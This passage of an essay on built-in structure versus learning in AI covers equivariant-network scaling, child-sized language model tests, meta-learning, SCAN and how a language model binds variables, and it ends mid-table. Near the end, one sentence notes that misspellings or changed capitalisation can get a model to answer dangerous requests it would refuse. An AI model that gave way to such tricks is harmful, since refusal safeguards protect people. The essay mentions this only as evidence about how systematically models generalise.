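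Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tried to isolate that contribution. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, and trained networks to predict the objects' positions at the next moment from their positions at two earlier ones. They compared a standard transformer with a network that was as similar as they could make it, except that rotating, shifting or reflecting its input was guaranteed to transform its output in the same way. They trained both using between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations per run.

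At every budget, the equivariant network's error was about half the other's. Brehmer and colleagues fitted these curves, where $C$ is the number of operations:

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}} \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The advantage is considerable, because the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. If extended, the curves would meet at around $10^{27}$ operations, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the gap might equally well stay the same or grow. Brehmer and colleagues decline to extrapolate, since they used at most a millionth of the computation that the largest language models of the time used.

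They also varied the amount of data while keeping the computation fixed. With little data, the standard transformer fell far behind. It caught up only when they trained it for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the same scenes. So extra passes can make up for missing structure, but only if the designers supply the symmetry through the copies instead.

Counting operations overstates the equivariant network's advantage, because its code used the chips less efficiently. Two networks with the same nominal compute budget could differ tenfold in actual training time, enough to cancel most of a thirteenfold advantage. Better code might fix that. Both networks also had some built-in structure for objects, the first item on Marcus's list. They had to move each object as a rigid whole, which had improved performance substantially in early trials.

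A constant advantage is compatible with a mild version of Sutton's view, in which structure gives only a head start. In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found an advantage that grows with scale, which is harder to reconcile with his view. They trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million molecules. The error fell as a power of the computation, with an exponent that depended on the network. The exponent was 0.14 for a network with no built-in rotational symmetry, 0.17 and 0.26 for two intermediate designs, and 0.40 for the one with the richest equivariant representation. Ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 28% in the first case and 60% in the last. The gap also widened when they measured actual training time.

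They also tried a soft version, penalizing the unconstrained network for errors on rotated copies of a molecule. This took six times the computation per molecule, and the power stayed at about 0.14. The result doesn't contradict the earlier calculation, because rotational symmetry is exact, and the best soft preference for an exact assumption is a hard constraint. The calculation also didn't include the computation needed to enforce the preference, which was the deciding factor here. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that a different penalty might do better.

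Their experiment isolates the effect of symmetry less well than Brehmer's, because its four networks also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms a single step of the calculation can include. The built-in symmetry may therefore not be the only reason for the better results. The models also had to fit on one graphics chip, and plain transformers were too unstable to include.

Another group did get a plain transformer to work on molecules. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, took the design of a language model, removed the position codes and trained a version with a billion adjustable numbers on four million molecular structures. They compared it with a small equivariant network of the same type as the best one in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study, at about the same number of operations:

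| | Plain transformer | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Average energy error (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Average force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Training speed (atoms per second) | about 42,000 | about 32,000 |

The transformer was about 9% better on energies and 41% worse on forces. The result is mixed, but it shows that a plain transformer can learn this physics. In its early layers, the transformer's attention to other atoms dropped off at 6 to 12 ångströms, the range at which designers of molecular networks usually cut off interactions by hand. In later layers, attention extended further when an atom was isolated, which a fixed cutoff can't do. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost perfectly.

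The last finding is weaker evidence for learning than it seems, because the transformer was trained on rotated copies of the data. Those copies supplied the symmetry that had been removed from the architecture, so "without physical priors" is an exaggeration.

The table also shows that the transformer ran faster despite its size, which Kreiman and colleagues attribute to years of work on hardware and software for transformers. Of all these experimental results, this one best supports Sutton's third premise. Specialised structure can hold a method back even when its assumption is true, because existing tools are built for more general methods. But someone could do the engineering needed to make specialised methods faster, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's equivariant networks kept their advantage when measured by actual training time.

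### What the success of learning shows

The strongest evidence for the empiricists is how much language models can now do without a built-in grammar or a built-in concept of an object. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

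Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his own bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that they exploit massive computation but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge through human-written text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

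The doubt shows that the first premise is ambiguous. A model trained on human text learns knowledge that came from people, but that knowledge isn't built-in structure, because the model acquired it from data. Language models are still a success for the empiricists on the question of built-in structure, but they show very little about whether machines can do without human knowledge.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that if AI systems turned out to be good models of human learning, this success would remove one of the main arguments for nativism without establishing the alternative.

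Rothschild considers it no longer plausible to argue that nativism must be true because no learning mechanism could account for the mind's abilities. He traces this argument back to Plato's *Meno* and quotes a 2002 version by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who claimed there were "principled reasons" why neural networks couldn't explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. But small, repeated corrections of error, applied to a large network, have produced systems that play games, write and reason. Rothschild calls his position a modest associationism, after the old theory that minds learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience.

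Strong empiricism requires a powerful learning mechanism that works without much structure made for particular domains. Rothschild argues that the success of AI doesn't show that learning can do without such structure. The same learning rule can train networks with very different amounts of built-in structure, as it did for both of Brehmer's transformers. A child could likewise learn by a general mechanism and still start life with a bias towards noticing objects, numbers or other people's goals. Psychologists have evidence for such biases, and a language model's performance doesn't count against it.

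Rothschild also thinks that accounts of AI's success give too much credit to scale. Researchers had to find a way to turn each problem into one that error correction could solve. For language, they hid a word and had the network predict it. For pictures, they added noise and had the network predict the noise. In chess, a win or loss at the end doesn't show which moves were good, so they trained networks to predict how promising a position was, using the network's own later estimates as targets. These training objectives are built-in structure, but they are general enough that Sutton could accept them among his methods of discovery. They don't work for everything. Rothschild mentions that deep networks still don't recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them, even with plenty of data.

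He claims that networks can feasibly learn visual recognition only with the kind of structure found in convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had shown otherwise six years earlier, but his main conclusion doesn't depend on that claim.

Sutton has a different objection to treating these systems as models of natural learning. He said in the same interview that supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answers, doesn't happen in nature: "Squirrels don't go to school." Rothschild replies that an animal can get its answers from experience. If a brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, it can check each prediction against what it then senses, which is close to how a language model learns from text. There is some evidence that brains do this, including dopamine signals that track the difference between expected and actual rewards, which Sutton helped to document.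 But language models learn from vastly more data than any human encounters, and a method that works with that much data may not be the one a child uses.

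## The case for building structure in: learning from little data

A child has heard perhaps 10 to 50 million words by the age of five, while large language models train on trillions. Nativists argue that children can learn so much from so few words only because they start with the right structure. If that is true of learners in general, a machine without such structure will need far more data than a child, and it may make mistakes in cases its training data don't cover.

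### The poverty of the stimulus

The classic version of this argument is about grammar. Chomsky called it the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Children who grow up with a language arrive at essentially the same grammar.
2. The sentences they hear are compatible with other grammars too.
3. A learner without biases specific to language would sometimes settle on one of those other grammars.
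4. So children have biases specific to language.

English speakers turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into the question "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" and reject "Is the boy who smiling can swim?", although hardly anyone has been taught the difference. A child who had heard only simple questions, such as "Can the boy swim?", might conclude that the first auxiliary verb (a word like "is" or "can") moves to the front. The correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, but the two rules give different results only in more complicated sentences.

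Such sentences are rare. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, cite a 2002 estimate by the linguists Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. In a broader collection of texts, they found 0.22%. At 0.1%, 10 million words would still contain 2,000 such sentences, assuming an average of five words per sentence. Children learn the rule gradually. In a 1987 experiment, children between about three and four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and those between four and a half and six did so 80% of the time.

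Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Every learner needs some bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows, but a general preference for simple rules might be enough. In their version of this premise, Yang and colleagues say only that it is "not obvious" how a general-purpose learner could pick the right grammar, yet they conclude that children "must" have linguistic biases. Someone could block that inference by building a general-purpose learner that succeeds on what a child hears.

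### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, makes a similar case about knowledge other than grammar. She proposes that infants have a few systems of "core knowledge" about objects, agents, number and places. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things, on the assumption that infants look longer at what is new or unexpected.

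In a 1983 study, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers took the block away. The infants then looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, which suggests they had taken the visible ends to be parts of a single object. Other experiments found that six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12, and that infants of about that age expect a hand to keep reaching for the same toy after the toy has moved. Disoriented toddlers use a room's shape to search for a hidden toy and ignore the colour of its walls.

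The reasoning resembles the argument about grammar. Infants share these expectations very early, when their experience is consistent with many others, so they probably didn't get them from experience alone. But a four-month-old has already had roughly a thousand waking hours of visual experience. Newly hatched chicks also treat a partly hidden shape as whole, and they are better evidence because researchers can control nearly everything the chicks see.

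Core knowledge shows that a learner can start with expectations about objects and still be extremely flexible. It also suggests what designers might build in, and Marcus drew on it for his list. But it can't show that a machine needs any of this built in. A chick has to cope with the world within hours of hatching, whereas a robot's designers can train it on years of video before it acts. Tenenbaum (2026), who builds models of human reasoning, takes findings from brain imaging and from language models trained on child-sized datasets as evidence that language alone isn't enough to build a thinking machine. Even if that is right, the missing part could come from other kinds of data, as LeCun expects.

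### Networks with a child's amount of text

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. BLiMP, the usual test of their grammar, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical in each pair. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 90%.

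Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. The best model reached 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. It had some help that children don't get. Many of these models go through their text up to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. Only about a tenth of the best model's text was speech addressed to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by another language model. But children can connect words with the people and things around them, which a model trained only on text can't do.

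Some of these networks also made the kind of mistake that premise 3 predicts. Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on conversations with children failed to follow the main-clause rule for questions. Most BabyLM entries also tended to follow superficial rules, such as whether "the" comes before "a", rather than grammatical ones when the training examples fitted both. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute nor prove the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. One network that matched children on the same input would refute premise 3, but however many networks fail, a better general-purpose learner might still succeed.

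BLiMP mostly tests common grammar, while nativists rely on rules for which children hear little evidence. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test of four such cases:

- **Questions**, with pairs like the one about the smiling boy.
- **Islands**, which are phrases that a question word can't move out of: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
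- **Binding**, which governs words like "herself": "The boy said the girl likes herself" but not "The boy said the girl likes himself".
- **"Wanna"**: "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained small transformers with GPT-2's design on text meant to resemble what children hear, about three quarters of it transcribed speech in the sets of up to 50 million words. From some training sets, they removed every sentence that directly demonstrated one of the rules. For comparison, they also trained a simple statistical model that predicts each word from the four before it. These are the percentages of pairs each model got right, with the demonstrating sentences removed in all but the last column:

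| | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Four-word model, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 56.9 | 51.9 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 61.4 | 81.5 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 43.1 | 73.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 92.1 |

Removing the demonstrations made no consistent difference. With 50 million words, the transformer averaged 69% without them and 67% with them. These networks could get what they learned about the rules from related sentences. This is relevant to premise 2, which nativists usually support by pointing out how rare the demonstrations are.

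On premise 3, Yang and colleagues argue that above-chance scores challenge the idea that innate syntax is the only route to such rules. The results for islands and binding support this argument, but the results for questions don't, because the four-word model has no way of representing a main clause and still did slightly better than the transformer. The transformer's score on questions didn't improve with more text. Much of its success with "wanna" could come from local word patterns, since the four-word model got three quarters of those pairs right.

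Children still seem to learn faster. They reach about 89% on binding by age six, compared with the transformer's 73% after 100 million words, though the comparison is rough because the children had to act out or produce sentences. More text closes much of the gap. The original GPT-2, which has the same design but trained on 40 gigabytes of text, got 79% of the question pairs right, though it did worse than chance on "wanna", a word that rarely appears in writing. Premise 3 therefore looks false if the learner can have unlimited data, but it remains open for a learner with only as much data as a child gets.

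If children's advantage comes from linguistic biases, giving a network similar biases should help. Yang and colleagues tried three additions to a small transformer with 10 million words of training text. They trained one version on nested brackets before English, steered the attention of another with grammatical analyses of the sentences, and made a third concentrate on nearby words at first, to imitate a young child's limited memory. The version with grammatical analyses did best on broad tests of grammar. On the four nativist cases, the benefits were small and inconsistent. That version improved on questions and binding but not on islands. Each addition was implemented only once, in one small model, so better implementations may exist, but these did not give the network a child's ability to learn from little data.

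### Instilling a bias through training

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used training to give a network a bias instead of changing its architecture. They first trained it on artificial languages to make it good at learning new ones.

They took their idea of a good bias from a symbolic program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi. The program is Bayesian, so it judges a rule both by how well it fits the examples and by its prior, which is how plausible the rule was beforehand. This prior favours rules with short descriptions. Given a few strings such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB, the program can work out "repeat AB". English has a similar pattern in "under the vase on the table in the library", where prepositions and noun phrases alternate. The program learns such toy languages from very few examples,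 but it is too slow to learn English.

McCoy and Griffiths wrote a generator that builds artificial languages out of operations such as joining, choosing, repeating and nesting, with simple languages coming up more often. They drew 25,000 languages from it. For each one, they copied the network, trained the copy on some strings from the language and measured its error on new strings. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would have learned the language better:

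$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\, \nabla_{\theta}\, L(\theta')$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the starting weights, $\theta'$ for the copy's weights after its training, $L(\theta')$ for the copy's error on new strings, and $\gamma$ for the size of the adjustment. Suppose a model has just one weight, whose best value is 9 for one language and 11 for another, and each training step covers half the remaining distance. One step from 0 leaves the weight off by 4.5 for the first language or 5.5 for the second. The procedure searches for starting points like 10, from which one step leaves the weight off by 0.5 for either language.

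The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. McCoy and Griffiths tested it on 56 new artificial languages. It learned them from about as few examples as the symbolic program, and it took at most five minutes per language, while the program took up to seven days. The same network with random starting weights needed around ten times as many examples. Ordinary training on the same 25,000 languages worked much less well than the special procedure. Transformers benefited less than LSTMs.

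English was a harder test. After training on 8.6 million words that parents had said to their children, the prepared network had a perplexity of 19.66, against 19.75 for a version that started with random weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so the improvement was tiny. The advantage was larger with less text. In an example from McCoy and Griffiths's 2023 preprint of the paper, preparation lowered the perplexity of a much smaller network, trained on a thirty-second of the text, from 57.4 to 51.2. The prepared network also coped better with long chains of phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", where practice with repetition should help.

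### What did the network acquire?

Two later papers dispute that the network acquired a preference for simple rules. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, repeated the procedure with 5,000 languages, favouring simple ones in some runs and complex ones in others. The networks learned equally well afterwards in either case. A single language could work as well as all 5,000 if it required something useful such as counting. One such language consists of ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC and so on. A similar kind of network that can't learn to count gained nothing from the procedure. Goodale and colleagues infer that the network acquires reusable mechanisms, such as counters, though they didn't look inside it for them.

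In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that a good starting point isn't a prior. In the one-weight example, a few unrepresentative strings might make 30 look like the best value. With enough training steps, the weight will end up near 30 wherever it started. A true prior would keep pulling it back, as the penalty on $c$ did in the number puzzle. McCoy and Griffiths trained their network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, its error on new strings tended to rise, a sign that it was memorising its examples.

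They also tested the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network could correctly end strings with up to 38 As. With 100,000 training strings, the limit was 45. The symbolic program had learned the rule itself, which works for any length. McCoy and Griffiths had missed this difference because their score considered only the 25 most probable strings. The procedure did help their network generalise well beyond the lengths it had seen, but it did not guarantee correct answers at every length, as an explicit rule does.

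Whether the result counts as built in depends on when the learner's experience begins. The network acquired its starting weights from data, but the designers made up those data to instil a bias, as they do with shifted copies of a photograph. If experience begins with the first English training data, the bias is built in, because the weights were set before then. But it is not much like what nativists have asked for, because repetition and nesting are useful well beyond language and nothing in the finished network is written in readable symbols.

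This makes the network harder to interpret. Designers who write a rule into a program know which rule it contains. McCoy and Griffiths could read the generator that produced their languages, but it took further experiments by other people to show that the network might have learned to count instead of acquiring a bias toward simplicity.

### When machines have little data too

An empiricist can accept all four steps of Chomsky's argument and still deny that AI needs built-in grammar. A chatbot doesn't have to learn English from only what a five-year-old has heard. Companies can get a trillion words of text, which is 20,000 times as much as 50 million. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, scored above 90% on every part of their test. Its training text probably includes linguists' discussions of sentences like those in the test, but its engineers don't have to care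 how it learned to handle them.

The reply works only where more data are available. BabyBabelLM, a collection of text suitable for simulating how children learn, covers more than 45 languages, but Bazin and colleagues report that it has 100 million words for some and only a million for others. A hospital can't collect a million cases of a disease that only a few hundred people have. In Brehmer and colleagues' simulations, built-in symmetry helped most when data were scarce.

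Even then, a network may be able to get its bias from other data. McCoy and Griffiths grant that a model like ChatGPT might do well on their artificial languages, although it would be a poor model of a child because it was trained on so much text. A small dataset is therefore an argument for built-in structure only when training on related data can't supply the same bias. Training on other languages might supply much of what is missing for a language with a million words of text. But there may be nothing similar to train on when the data are measurements of an unfamiliar physical system, and the designers may know an exact symmetry that they could build in.

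## Whether networks can learn to follow rules

McCoy and Griffiths's network learned to finish strings of As and Bs up to a certain length, while the symbolic program it imitated learned a rule that works at any length. Nativists have long suspected that networks in general can become very good at cases like those in their training data, but won't learn rules that apply to any input unless designers build in the machinery for handling rules. For decades researchers could only test this by checking which answers networks got right. More recently they have also traced how successful networks reach their answers.

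### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the idea that the mind works as a neural network does. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that this could not be a new theory of thought:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs.
2. Classical symbol systems explain this. If a thought is put together from reusable parts, as a sentence is, then whatever can build one of these thoughts can build the other.
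3. A neural network either has structured representations of this kind or lacks them.
4. If it lacks them, it doesn't explain why thought is systematic, since a network could just as well have one thought without the other.
5. If it has them, it is a classical symbol system that happens to run on a network.
6. So networks offer no alternative to symbols as a theory of thought.

Critics have attacked several parts of the argument. Some deny that people are as systematic as premise 1 requires. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assumed connectionists were doing without structured representations, when many had been trying to build them into networks. But that reply raises the issue in premise 5. *Systematicity redux* describes the challenge as explaining systematicity *without* implementing a "language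 of thought", Fodor's name for the mind's inner symbol system.

Premise 5 is hardly an objection for AI, because an engineer who wants a reliable machine doesn't mind if it turns out to be a symbol system underneath. The argument also leaves open where the symbols must come from. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could wire a network to run a classical system, and connectionists agreed. A network that learned to run one would fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion, but it would be a serious problem for Marcus, who holds that designers must build in the symbol-handling machinery.

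### Infants and nonsense syllables

Marcus wanted evidence that people handle variables from very early in life. In 1999 he and three colleagues played short nonsense sentences to seven-month-old infants. Some infants heard sentences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played both patterns with new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The infants listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before.

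Knowing which syllable tends to follow "ga" doesn't help predict what follows "wo". Marcus concluded that the infants had learned something like "the third item is the same as the first", which holds whatever the items are. To apply that rule, a learner needs variable binding, the ability to link a placeholder (here A) to a particular value (here "wo") and to link it to something else in the next sentence.

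The experiment doesn't show that infants are born with this ability, since they had already heard seven months of speech. They may also not need algebraic rules to pass, because noticing whether two neighbouring syllables are the same is enough to tell the patterns apart. The connectionists Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman disputed Marcus's conclusion in the same year. Still, the task is a clean test of whether a learner can apply a pattern to items it has never met in that pattern, and researchers used it again a quarter of a century later to test language models.

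### Jump, walk and turn left

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, made a larger test out of the same idea. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. One of them is "jump opposite left after walk around left". The word "after" means that the second half comes first. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. The right answer is therefore:

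LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

A learner that understands each word can work out any command, including ones it has never seen. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, and held back different commands for testing:

| Commands held back for the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
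| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", which training shows only on its own | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", which training shows only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks recombined familiar pieces very well. In the random test, a network trained on 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. But the networks failed almost completely on commands that combined "jump" with other words, even though they had learned what "jump" meant and had been trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice".

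The networks may have handled "turn left" better because many other commands in their training involved turning left, so that action appeared in all sorts of sequences. The jumping action appeared only after the bare word "jump". Lake and Baroni also compared the networks' internal representations of the commands and found that "run" was close to "look" and "walk", while "jump" was not close to any other command. A network that doesn't represent "jump" as the same sort of word as "walk" is unlikely to treat it in the same way.

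Even the 90% score with "turn left" came with strange mistakes. One network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", though it is hard to imagine a person who could do only the first. More examples helped only gradually, whereas someone who has grasped the rule for "twice" doesn't need dozens of examples for each new verb. When the researchers added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the rest was 38%, and with 32 it was 88%.

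Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks couldn't extract systematic rules from data. They also granted that the "jump" test may be too opaque for a machine, because nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that SCAN doesn't always measure the kind of generalisation its designers had in mind. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, networks that did well in one direction didn't necessarily do well in the other. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later beat recurrent ones on SCAN, but their mistakes were unsystematic too, so they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

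### Practice at learning new words

Six years later, the same two researchers solved the "jump" problem with a standard transformer by changing the training but not the architecture. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave the network a long series of small puzzles, each in a new made-up language with a randomly generated grammar. Each puzzle consisted of a few example instructions with their outputs, followed by a new instruction for the network to carry out. Memorising meanings did not help, because every puzzle gave the words new ones. The network could reuse only the skill of working out what words mean and combining them.

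Lake and Baroni used meta-learning, as McCoy and Griffiths did. McCoy and Griffiths's network still had to adjust its weights for each new language, but Lake and Baroni froze their network's weights after training, so it had to learn each new language from only the examples in its input.

The researchers gave 25 people a puzzle of this kind, with 14 examples and 10 new instructions. People gave exactly the right output 80.7% of the time. When the researchers sampled answers from their most systematic network, 82.4% were right, and when they always took its top answer, all were right. On instructions that needed longer outputs than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network got 77.8%. People and the network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes, such as translating every word into exactly one symbol. This similarity is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately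 mixed such mistakes into the training answers at roughly the rate at which people make them.

With a version of the same training, error fell below 1% on SCAN's "jump" test and on similar parts of COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Those parts of COGS cover new words and new combinations of words, but not new sentence structures.

Lake and Baroni's architecture has no symbolic machinery or hand-designed inductive biases, as they emphasise, but they built useful information into the training data. For SCAN, they made the practice puzzles by swapping the meanings of words of the same type, so that "jump" might mean walking in one puzzle and looking in another. This taught the network that these verbs are interchangeable, which is exactly the information missing from the original test. Designers can do much the same with shifted copies of photographs.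 The result shows that a network can learn to generalise systematically, but also that it needed training designed to encourage this.

### Where the tests stand now

By 2025 Lake and McCoy had joined three other researchers in arguing, in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), that the old behavioural case for symbols no longer held. Networks trained from scratch on a single dataset like SCAN still show the old failures, even with newer architectures and perfectly systematic data. Large language models do much better. They can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, which is unlikely to have been in their training text, and they are fluent in programming languages. Even in GPT-2's output, about two thirds of the sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text.

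Large language models have improved quickly at this kind of generalisation. In a 2023 news release from New York University, Devitt reported that GPT-4 had trouble with Lake and Baroni's puzzles and did worse than both people and the researchers' small network. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* has since found human-like compositional generalisation in large language models when they learn from examples in the prompt, on a task where ordinary weight training fails. It cites the possible explanation that ordinary text often introduces something new and then uses it, so predicting the next word may give a model much the same practice that Lake and Baroni's puzzles gave their network.

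Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between models and people, though they call it "smaller than ever before". A misspelling or changed capitalization can get a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Image generators sometimes give a property to the wrong object. People aren't perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they are more likely to misjudge whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

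*Neuro-symbolic NLP*, a 2026 review of systems that combine networks with symbols, is much harsher and states flatly that transformers fail on SCAN. But its figures, around 20% on longer sequences and close to zero in some other cases, match Lake and Baroni's from 2017, which came from networks that weren't transformers. The review also describes the Compositional Program Generator, a system with composition built in, which got every SCAN test right after 14 training examples, where ordinary networks need almost 17,000. It acknowledges that modified training data can bring networks close to a perfect score, but considers this a way of avoiding the problem. That objection seems unfair when the aim is a network that works, but it is reasonable when designers can't tell beforehand which combinations the data will lack, because they then don't know what examples to add.

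Test scores, however high, can't show whether a network has learned a rule or many special cases that happen to cover the test. So researchers have begun to look for the rule itself.

### Variables in a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Marcus's infant task to Llama3-70B, an open-weights language model. (This is not the Yang whose group tested grammar on small transformers.) Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first two items of a third. The researchers picked the items at random from the model's vocabulary, so the model couldn't rely on associations between particular words. It completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

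Suppose the prompt is "lamp river lamp", "chair moon chair", "stone cloud", and the model has to continue. The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "stone". Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head produce it, one after another:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, do their work at the last word of each complete example. At the second "lamp", such a head matches the word with the first "lamp". An ordinary head might now copy the word. This one adds the *position* of the match to the stream, which amounts to "same as the first". The second "chair" gets the same label, although it has nothing to do with lamps. The label plays the part of the variable A. In an ABB example, the match would be with the second word and the label would be B.
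2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, do their work at the end of the prompt, where the next word is due. They attend to the last words of both complete examples, collect the label A from each, and predict that another A comes next. At this stage nothing has determined which word that will be.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the late layers, attend to the word that fills the A position in the unfinished example and copy it. That word is "stone".

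An ordinary computer program does something similar when it uses an address in memory to fetch whatever is stored there.

To test this account, the researchers had to separate the variable from the word, which normally go together. They used patching, a method in which one runs a model on one text, saves part of its internal activity, and inserts that activity while the model runs on another text. If the answer changes, the inserted activity carried something that matters for it. Yang and colleagues chose pairs of texts for which a variable and a word would have different effects. Here is a shortened version, in which the model is running on "lamp river lamp, stone cloud" and would normally answer "stone":

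| | Text that supplies the activity | Answer if the activity carries the variable | Answer if it carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable test | "river lamp lamp, cloud stone" (ABB, so the answer is "stone") | cloud | stone |
| Word test | "lamp river lamp, cloud stone" (ABA, so the answer is "cloud") | stone | cloud |

In the variable test, both texts lead to the answer "stone", which is the A in one text and the B in the other. If the inserted activity means "a B comes next", the model should produce the B of the text it is running on, "cloud". Neither text alone would lead to that answer.

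The researchers measured how far each insertion pushed the model towards the new answer. If $\ell$ is the model's score for a word before the insertion and $\ell^*$ is its score afterwards, the effect is

$$s = (\ell^*_{\text{cloud}} - \ell^*_{\text{stone}}) - (\ell_{\text{cloud}} - \ell_{\text{stone}})$$

If "stone" was ahead by 5 before and "cloud" is ahead by 2 afterwards, $s$ is 7.

The results matched the proposal. In the variable test, insertions had an effect at the last word of each example in the early layers and at the end of the prompt in the middle layers. In the word test, the effect came in later layers, again at the end of the prompt. When Yang and colleagues switched off the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all the low-scoring heads in the same layers to do the same damage. They ran these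 insertions and deletions on only 20 prompts each. For the insertion test, they chose prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the experiments explain its successes better than its errors.

The variables also weren't entirely abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head depended mostly on whether a word was an A or a B but also slightly on the word itself. Yang and colleagues therefore think the model carries out the three steps only approximately. They suggest this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others when the logic is the same, a weakness that people share.

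### How a small network learned to follow a chain

Llama3-70B was fully trained when Yang and colleagues examined it, so their study can't show how its variables developed. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer of their own, with 37.8 million adjustable numbers, and examined it at many points along the way. Its task was to read a small program and give the value of a variable. A short version looks like this:

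```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. Since z equals q, q equals b and b equals 8, the answer is 8, and the lines about k and m are distractions. The real programs had 16 assignments and chains of up to four steps. The researchers generated 500,000 programs and used 90% of them for training.

The network improved in sudden jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network was doing |
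|---|---|---|
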